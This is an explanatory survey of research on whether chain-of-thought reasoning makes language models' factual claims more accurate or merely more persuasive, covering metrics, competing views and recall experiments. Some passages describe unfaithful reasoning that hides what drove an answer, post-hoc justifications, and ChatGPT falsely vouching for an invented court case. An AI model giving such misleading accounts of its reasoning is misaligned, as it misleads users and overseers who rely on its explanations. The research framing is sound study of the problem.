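# Does asking a language model to reason make its factual claims more accurate, or only more persuasive?

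## What it means to elicit reasoning, and how accuracy and persuasion are measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When asked a factual question, it may answer at once, or it may first write intermediate steps, which can run from several sentences to several pages. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and eliciting reasoning means getting a model to write them before its answer. A user can do this with a prompt or with worked examples, and the large developers now also train a reasoning mode into their models.

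The technique became known for its results on arithmetic and logic puzzles, where it helps a great deal. It is less obvious why writing more text first should help with plain facts. Nobody can work out the year of a treaty by reasoning, and the model's training either left some record of it or didn't. People also read some of this text, and a page of sensible-looking steps may make them more willing to believe the conclusion, whether or not it is true. Eliciting reasoning could therefore change both how many of a model's factual claims are true and how many of them people believe. These need separate measurements, because both can rise at once.

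### From worked examples to a built-in mode

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that before the phrase "chain of thought" became common, some researchers had models write intermediate computations in "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving computer programs. The standard method comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved questions into a prompt so that the model continues the pattern, was already common. Wei and colleagues added the working between each question and its answer. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the total, 11, but theirs also shows that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight examples like this, a large model writes its own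 steps for the next question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried. Small models produced fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

A few of the examples were about facts. One asks whether a pear would sink in water, and its chain of thought gives a pear's density as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, notes that this is less than water's, and concludes that the pear would float. The written step supplies a fact that the question never mentions, and the answer then follows from it. (If the step had put the density at 1.6, the wrong answer would have followed just as smoothly.)

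The order of the reasoning and the answer mattered. When Wei and colleagues had the model answer first and reason afterwards, it scored about the same on the maths problems as it did with no reasoning.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed that the worked examples were optional. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and the resulting text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to extract a short final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A later refinement, self-consistency, samples several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common final answer.

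Today's models mostly need no such prompting, because developers train them to reason. In the usual method, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that led to correct answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, applied this to trivia questions. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point, an answer that merely contained the reference earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the steps did not have to be true or even intelligible to a person. Ma and Hewitt hoped the model would learn to write whatever helps it recall the fact. For instance, listing Australia's big cities and then considering the idea of a purpose-built capital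 might help it recall that the capital is Canberra.

Users can often adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers effort settings ranging from "none" to "max", though the options vary by model. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar scale in *Steering thinking*. The model almost always reasons at the default "high" setting but skips reasoning for simple tasks at "low". According to the same page, a simple factual question may get a direct answer with no reasoning. Google lists fact retrieval among the easy tasks that don't require reasoning, with "Where was DeepMind founded?" as its example. That advice amounts to a claim about accuracy that experiments can test.

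### One question, with and without reasoning

The cleanest check is a reasoning toggle, an experiment that runs the same model with reasoning on and off so that nothing else differs. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models with a built-in reasoning switch. They asked closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. One was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and then gave the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a mechanism, so it doesn't show how often reasoning helps.

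Older models have no switch for turning reasoning on or off, so researchers approximate one with prompts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, told models either to think step by step or to give the answer immediately. They also tracked how far into each reply the answer appeared, since a model may reason even when told not to. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), the newer models reasoned by default, and the researchers prompted older ones, such as GPT-4.1, to do something similar.

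The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from the newest commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models don't accept the "none" setting. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, users can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Google has the same rule for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outside researchers can still compare low effort with high effort on these models, but a low setting may include some reasoning. Much of the evidence from clean comparisons of reasoning with no reasoning therefore comes from models at least a generation behind.

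### What the reader actually sees

When a 2022-style prompt elicits reasoning, the reader sees the whole chain of thought in the reply. A model trained to reason may instead show the reader any of several quite different texts. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) carefully distinguishes these texts.

The reasoning trace is the full, unedited chain of thought of a model trained to reason. It can be long and repetitive, and it comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer. A summary of the trace is a shorter, tidier version written by someone or something else. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been given, so it can't have influenced that answer, however convincing it sounds. A different model may have written it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, one model produced the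 traces and answers, a second summarized the traces, and a third wrote the post-hoc explanations.

The major vendors mostly show summaries of a model's reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google offers what it calls thought summaries. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought through its developer interface. A different model summarizes it, and with recent Claude models, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. Studies of how people react to raw reasoning therefore involve text that most of these companies' customers never see.

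OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the question as straightforward and Paris as a well-known fact, then mentions adding a hint of the city's charm but ends in favor of brevity. The answer is a single sentence. The summary sounds assured, but it contains nothing that would help a reader who didn't already know the capital to check the answer.

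### Measuring the answers

Suppose a grader sorts a model's answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult closed-book questions, do exactly this. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without a reliable source counts as an abstention. Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. Then:

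accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

abstention rate = *a* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Models with the same accuracy can have very different hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high effort) tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49.

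The hallucination rate has a quirk that matters for comparisons with and without reasoning. Imagine a model that gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. With reasoning it gets 55 right, gets 27 wrong and abstains on 18. It now makes fewer false statements than before, yet its hallucination rate has gone up to 27/45, or 60%, because the pool of questions it failed has shrunk faster than the number of wrong answers. A rising hallucination rate on its own doesn't establish that a model is saying more false things. (Some studies use the same name for the share of all answers that are wrong, which behaves differently.)

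Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 160 of them will be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong.

Faithfulness has no equally simple formula. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, whether that answer is true or false. An unfaithful one can also end in a true answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

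### Measuring the readers

The basic measure on the reader's side is the acceptance rate, the share of answers that a reader judges correct. It has to be calculated separately for right answers (*R*) and wrong answers (*W*). Discrimination is the difference, *R* − *W*. A reader who accepts every answer has an acceptance rate of 100% but a discrimination of zero. A reader who decides by tossing a coin also has a discrimination of zero, on average.

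Palod and colleagues measure something else, which they call false trust: among the answers that a reader accepts, the share that are wrong.

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

In their experiment, high-school graduates judged answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were paid a small amount for each correct judgement. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Those who saw the answers without any reasoning or explanation accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, which gives a discrimination of 6.2 percentage points and a false trust of 47.3%. They could barely tell right from wrong, as one would expect, since the problems were chosen to be too hard for them.

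False trust depends on the model as well as on the reader. If the model answers every question and its accuracy is *A*, then:

false trust = (1 − *A*)*W* / (*A R* + (1 − *A*)*W*)

When readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *R* equals *W*, both cancel out, and false trust equals the model's error rate, 1 − *A*. False trust is the same whether these readers accept 10% of answers or 90%, so it doesn't measure gullibility. It can also fall simply because the model became more accurate.

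### A worked example

The measures can diverge, as in this invented example. A model answers all 100 questions it is asked, getting 50 right without reasoning and 60 right with it. Readers accept 60% of the answers when they see no reasoning and 80% when they see it. In both cases, they accept right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accuracy) | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
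| Wrong answers | 50 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate, right or wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 32 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| False trust | 50% | 40% |

The model's answers have become both more accurate and more persuasive, and readers end up with 18 more true beliefs and 2 more false ones. They would have accepted 24 wrong answers if only accuracy had risen, with acceptance still at 60%, and 40 if only acceptance had risen, to 80%. With both changes, they accept 32, close to the original 30. Reasoning cut the number of wrong answers by a fifth, from 50 to 40, so any acceptance rate above 75% increases the number of wrong answers readers accept.

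Reasoning can therefore make answers both more accurate and more persuasive, and finding one effect is no evidence against the other. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which quantity one cares about. People who act on the answers they accept will go wrong less often per decision, because false trust fell from 50% to 40%. But the number of falsehoods people come to believe rose slightly, from 30 to 32. Discrimination stayed at zero, so seeing the reasoning did not help readers catch the model's mistakes. They now accept 80% of wrong answers, up from 60%.

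## Three views of what reasoning does to a factual claim

Researchers disagree about how a chain of thought affects the model's answer and the reader, largely because they disagree about what kind of text it is.

Some see reasoning as computation, in which writing steps gives the model more processing and more material to draw on, so it finds facts it would otherwise miss. Others see it as justification. In their view, the model writes text that sounds like reasoning because it learned from people who reason, and nothing ties that text to the truth or to the model's inner workings. (*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same labels, computation and rationalisation.) Researchers who study how people use advice from AI systems tend to ask whether the text makes the answer easier to check than to work out. If it doesn't, they think, it won't help a reader decide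 what to believe, however the model came to write it.

### Reasoning as computation

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A transformer can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass through the layers, which gives the model an intermediate result to build on.

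*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve by answering directly. One example is working out where five cups end up after a long list of rearrangements. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the last, so a longer list calls for a longer sequence of steps. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, if it answers directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, and the cups problem isn't one of them. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve.

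If the number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model is still limited to problems in the complexity class AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic chain adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds significant power on sequential problems.

These are theorems about what a transformer could compute with the right weights. They don't obviously apply to recalling the year of a treaty, which isn't much like tracking cups. The computation view needs a further argument about memory to cover factual recall.

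*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts that a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't reach from the question (the lost keys). For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't separate this failure from a missing fact, but the paper's definitions do. A model *encodes* a fact if, without reasoning, it can usually supply the fact when given the passage where it appeared, cut off just before the crucial words. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers correctly however the question is phrased and in either direction, such as from band to club or from club to band. Reasoning can help with facts that are encoded but not known. If a fact was never stored, a model may still infer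 it from others or make an educated guess, but this is less reliable and may encourage hallucination.

Gekhman and colleagues propose two ways that writing out its reasoning could help a model recall a fact it has stored but can't otherwise retrieve. The first is a computational buffer. Extra tokens mean extra passes through the layers, which the model can use to refine its answer regardless of what the tokens are. The second is factual priming. In a theory from 1970s psychology, thinking of one concept activates related concepts and makes them easier to recall, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a model writes down related facts before it answers. They acknowledge that the model generates these facts itself, so if it invents one, it may then answer incorrectly.

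The computation view, at least in its original form, also holds that reasoning can help readers check an answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" that suggests how a model might have reached its answer and gives people a chance to find where it went wrong. For example, a reader who knows that pears float can see that a density of 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre is wrong for a pear, and discard the answer. Wei and colleagues added that fully characterizing the model's computations remained an open question.

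*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this idea but also discusses a stronger version of it, in which the text may be part of the computation itself when the problem is hard enough, in a form that people can read. It would then matter much less whether the text accurately describes some other, hidden process.

### Reasoning as justification

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue the opposing case. They accept that writing intermediate tokens makes models more accurate, but deny that this gives a reader any reason to take the tokens at face value. They point out that training usually rewards only the final answer, so a trace full of errors earns the same reward as a sound one if both reach the right answer.

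The traces read like thinking partly because the models learned from huge amounts of human writing and reproduce its habits, including "hmm" and "wait a minute". Developers add to the effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that an early version of its R1 model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and it trained the released version partly to stop this. Developers also train chat models on human preferences, which pushes any explanation in the visible reply toward what people like, even if the hidden trace is left alone.

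DeepSeek also drew attention to an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had just realized something. People say "aha" when they suddenly change their minds. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a model has no lasting inner state that could change like this, and that the next pass differs only in having one more token to read. This objection seems weaker than their argument about rewards, because the pass that produced the word processed the earlier text and may have detected a real contradiction in it.

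They offer a tentative account of how the tokens could help without meaning what they seem to mean. Let *T* be the text of a task and *A* some additional text. For many tasks there may be an *A* such that

P(the model solves *T* when given *T* + *A*) > P(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone)

Training a model to reason would then mean training it to write a useful *A* for each task. The inequality doesn't require *A* to be true, relevant or even readable. Gibberish can make a model break its safety rules, so text can evidently affect a model's output without meaning anything to a person.

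Traces can still make sense on this view. Kambhampati and colleagues say only that they may do so by accident, and may do so less as developers do more training that rewards answers alone. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same research group, allows that specialists may still learn something about how a model works from the tokens, but objects to treating them as meaningful to the end user.

Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a trustworthy chain of thought would need. Its steps would have to be sound by the normal standards of reasoning. They would have to matter causally: if someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was idle. And they would have to be complete, disclosing everything that influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it meets all three conditions. (The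 usual, narrower sense of faithfulness doesn't require the steps to be sound.)

In one illustration, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm after a prompt that includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may write out all the usual steps, including the Pythagorean theorem, and then answer 32 instead of 30 without mentioning the hint.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of transformers makes such gaps hard to avoid. To answer 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall a memorized fact, use the eight times table and carry out the division, all at once. A chain of thought that walks through long division captures at best one of these routes. People similarly give sincere, plausible reasons for choices that had other causes, though the paper does not claim that models think like people. Its main concern is misplaced trust, to which researchers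 are also prone. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model or dataset interpretable.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model just runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to the training data, weights or activations behind the first answer, so it can't report on them. Sarkar calls the new text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to explain. Asking for the answer and explanation together ("What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.") doesn't help, in Sarkar's view, because the explanation is still only predicted text.

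Asking a model to check its own factual claims can fail, as it did for the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that he could find it on legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Sarkar's argument applies more clearly to post-hoc explanations like that one than to reasoning that comes before an answer. Sarkar sees some value in exoplanations, provided nobody mistakes them for reports of what the model did. For example, arguments for and against an answer can prompt a user to think harder about it. Sarkar counts links to web sources as true explanations, because they don't depend on the model's own claims.

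### Reasoning as something to check

For someone with one decision to make, it may not matter much whether an explanation is faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of an AI system's advice is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the advice. The paper is about AI advice in general and predates today's reasoning models, but its argument easily applies to them.

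Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the system draws the path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works however the system found the path, even if it guessed and drew the line afterwards to justify the guess. Fok and Weld compare the line to a certificate in complexity theory. Deciding whether a network's points can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match can take exponential time, but checking a proposed coloring only requires looking at each link once. A written proof can be checked in much the same way, and so can the sum about Roger's tennis balls.

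The help can be lopsided. A line that runs through a wall shows that the system made an error, but the maze may still have a path. It also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the system claims that one is the nearest, drawing the route to that exit leaves the claim almost as hard to check as before. Fok and Weld suggest that showing the shortest route to all three exits would solve the problem. (Even then, the reader has to trust that each route really is the shortest.)

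A system that is usually wrong can still improve a person's accuracy if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time alone, and a system that is right 10% of the time but whose explanations always let the person tell whether its answer is right. The person accepts 100% of the system's right answers and 0% of its wrong ones, and works out the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

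A bare date or name offers much less to check. A model asked for the tenth king of Nepal might list the kings in order in its chain of thought. This looks like working, but a reader would need a reliable list of Nepal's kings to confirm it, and could simply find the tenth name there. The reasoning therefore saves no effort. It might still expose an error if it contradicts itself, say by listing only nine kings before giving the tenth, but this helps only sometimes because a wrong list can easily be consistent.

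A quotation from a trusted source can let the reader check a factual claim. In Fok and Weld's example, a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers Ulm and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted source, the reader can verify the answer at a glance. If a model wrote the same sentence from memory, it would look identical but wouldn't verify the answer.

Fok and Weld give two general reasons why explanations rarely reveal mistakes. A system can be wrong for a reason that sounds credible, or right for a bad reason. In the second case, a careful reader may reject a correct answer, or at best has to start again from scratch. People also don't check everything they could. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats this partly as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the effort of doing the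 task themselves and the reward for getting it right.

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should generally defer to the system, even though they will occasionally accept an error. Fok and Weld would judge the person's policy for deferring rather than the outcome of each decision.

### What each view predicts

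Few of these researchers state their claims in terms of acceptance rates, but their arguments imply predictions. The table compares a model that reasons and shows its reasoning with the same model when it gives only an answer.

| View | Accuracy | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Rises for facts the model has stored but can't easily reach | Rises | Falls, because false steps give errors away |
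| Justification | May rise, but not because the steps are true | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Checking | No prediction | Rises | Falls if the reader can check the steps cheaply; otherwise rises too |

The justification and checking views predict the same thing about readers when the claim is just a date or a name. Their predictions differ for mazes, proofs and sums, where an explanation can help a reader even if the model made it up after reaching its answer.

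The computation view combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about readers, and the second doesn't follow from the first. If reasoning works as a computational buffer, its words may be useless to a reader. The text that Ma and Hewitt trained their model to write may be useless to a reader too, since it only has to help the model recall the fact. Someone can therefore hold the computation view about accuracy and the justification view about readers.

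*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates three things that usually change together when a model reasons: the written text, the hidden states inside the network, and the amount of sequential computing. If the reasoning happens in the text, changing a step should change the answer. If the gains come from the amount of computing, other ways of using the same amount should help about as much. If the reasoning happens in the hidden states, the model should often settle on an answer before the text states it. Wang thinks hidden states are the best default explanation, but allows that written steps matter more on tasks that force the model to depend on them. Recalling a single fact doesn't look like such a task, so the theorems about serial computation give little reason to trust the text there.

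The views part on these questions:

1. Does reasoning help a model recall facts? The computation view fails for factual claims if it doesn't. The justification view could survive either result.
2. Does reasoning lead models to answer when they do not know? An honest search of memory should sometimes come back empty and end in abstention. A model that has learned to justify answers can always write something.
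3. Does the written reasoning produce the answer or justify it?
4. Does reasoning make models more confident in wrong answers? If the steps test an answer, confidence ought to drop when they go badly.
5. Does agreement among repeated answers show that they are right? Several chains of thought may reach the same answer because it is true, or because the model keeps making the same mistake.
6. Do people who see the reasoning accept more wrong answers? The last column of the table turns on this.
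7. Are arguments for false claims as persuasive as arguments for true ones? Readers can use reasoning to catch errors only if the false arguments are weaker in some way they can notice.
8. Does reasoning sway AI judges? A model that grades answers may know facts that a human reader would have to look up, so it could be harder to fool.
9. Can training or debate make reasoning more truthful and easier to judge? Kambhampati and colleagues would let the trace be unreadable and verify the answer separately. Barez and colleagues still hope to make the text itself more faithful.

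## Does reasoning help a model recall facts?

In 2024, the best evidence suggested that reasoning did little for factual questions. Sprague and colleagues screened 4,642 papers from three conferences that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. They didn't count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computing than a direct answer and they thought a fair comparison would give both the same amount.

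Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on maths, from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions, and from 73.3% to 77.5% on knowledge questions. Much of the gain on knowledge questions came from calculation. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average gain was less than one percentage point.

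These experiments hardly tested recall, though. All four knowledge datasets were multiple choice, so the model only had to recognize the right answer, and a model can often recognize an answer that it can't produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared direct questions (where did Oasis play its first gig?) with reverse ones (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). When the models had to supply the answer, 12 of 13 had more trouble with the reverse questions. When they could choose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss the failures that reasoning might fix. Sprague and colleagues also studied only prompting, and left out models specially trained to use chain of thought.

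### Turning reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested closed-book recall in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. They took 1,000 hard questions from the SimpleQA-Verified benchmark and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off.

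Their main measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If *c* of the 100 answers to a question are right, the estimate for that question is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(100 − *c*, *k*) / C(100, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no right answer. With 5 right answers in 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. The score for a question set is the average over its questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

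Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning raised pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, for all three models on both question sets. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and at some values of *k*, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, a model without it should catch up when given enough tries, but the models mostly didn't. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that reasoning lets models reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

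A model that guesses more widely would also score better on pass@*k*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* checked for this by sampling eight answers to each question. Wider guessing makes it more likely that at least one of the eight is right, but it can't make nearly all of them right. For most of the models trained to reason, reasoning made both outcomes more likely. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemma 3 models to think step by step, they more often got at least one answer right but less often got most of them right, which looks like wider guessing. Prompted and trained reasoning may therefore affect recall differently, which would help explain the poor results of 2024. The researchers caution that the models also differ in size and other training.

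People usually see only one answer, so ordinary accuracy matters more to them. Ma and Hewitt measured it on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions from real Google searches (Natural Questions). They turned reasoning off by making the model leave its reasoning section empty. The table combines their results with those of Gekhman and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
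|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% |

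The gains range from less than one point to almost 15. The smallest model gained least, perhaps because it had stored few of the facts. Ma and Hewitt's method may exaggerate the benefit, since a model that normally reasons may do badly when forced to skip that step. This matters less for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is designed to run with or without reasoning. None of these scores measures whether reasoning also led the models to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have abstained.

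### Simple questions benefit too

Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helps more on complex questions than on simple ones. We might expect a larger benefit on complex questions if reasoning helped by breaking them into parts. The comparison used labels in SimpleQA-Verified that mark whether each question takes several steps or requires reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't rule out that the complex questions got no benefit at all. Only about a tenth of the questions take several steps, however, so the estimates for the complex group are rough.

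Reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, but it helps more reliably when a question requires linking several facts. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that require up to six facts in a row. To answer one of the shorter questions, a model must work out when a Russian scientist died, given only that he won the physics Nobel Prize in the year Vladimir Putin was first elected president. On single-fact questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 46.8% to 52.1% but lowered the smaller Qwen3-14B's from 46.2% to 45.4%. On six-fact questions, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27.2% to 41.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 21.9% to 40.4%.

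### Which facts come back

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it, which makes it possible to test whether reasoning helps a model recall facts it already encodes. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them on the paper's strict test of four questions per fact. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

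In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. One would expect this if reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

Reasoning helped most where models had the most trouble recalling facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. GPT-5 also gained more on reverse questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points).

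These figures may somewhat overstate how well models know and recall facts. Some passages in the encoding test may contain enough clues for a good guess, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. The recovery rates also count only the facts that reasoning brought back, not those that a model could recall directly but lost when it reasoned. Wikipedia facts are also fairly prominent. On the harder SimpleQA-Verified questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give the right answer about 72% of the time even with reasoning on.

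### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the content of its reasoning or only the extra computation that comes with writing it. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about a question, replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Compared with no reasoning, the repeated phrase raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

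One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off and correctly answered 2018 with reasoning on, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

The single phrase was a control for the possibility that a model does better in reasoning mode simply because its developer trained it more in that mode. If that were the whole explanation, one "Let me think." should work as well as hundreds. The long filler consistently did better, so the extra length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens and then shrank.

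The model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with its ordinary reasoning. Meaningless filler produced about 77% of the gain from reasoning on the first set and 87% on the second. These shares are approximate because the scores for ordinary reasoning leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions. But even if the model had answered all of these questions correctly every time, filler would still have produced about 60% and 75% of the gain.

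So most of the improvement in single answers doesn't seem to require meaningful text. This fits Kambhampati and colleagues' suggestion that added text can help a model even if it means nothing. The words in ordinary reasoning traces may still help, since a model may have two ways to reach the same fact, just as a person might remember a name either by waiting or by going through the alphabet. Models may also have gained the ability to benefit from filler text fairly recently. Earlier tests, including one by Wei and colleagues in 2022, found no benefit from filler, but those models had no special training in reasoning.

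### What the recalled facts add

Filler never fully matched ordinary reasoning on pass@*k*, so Gekhman and colleagues examined the reasoning traces. They found few logical derivations. Mostly the model listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described how it would search for the answer.

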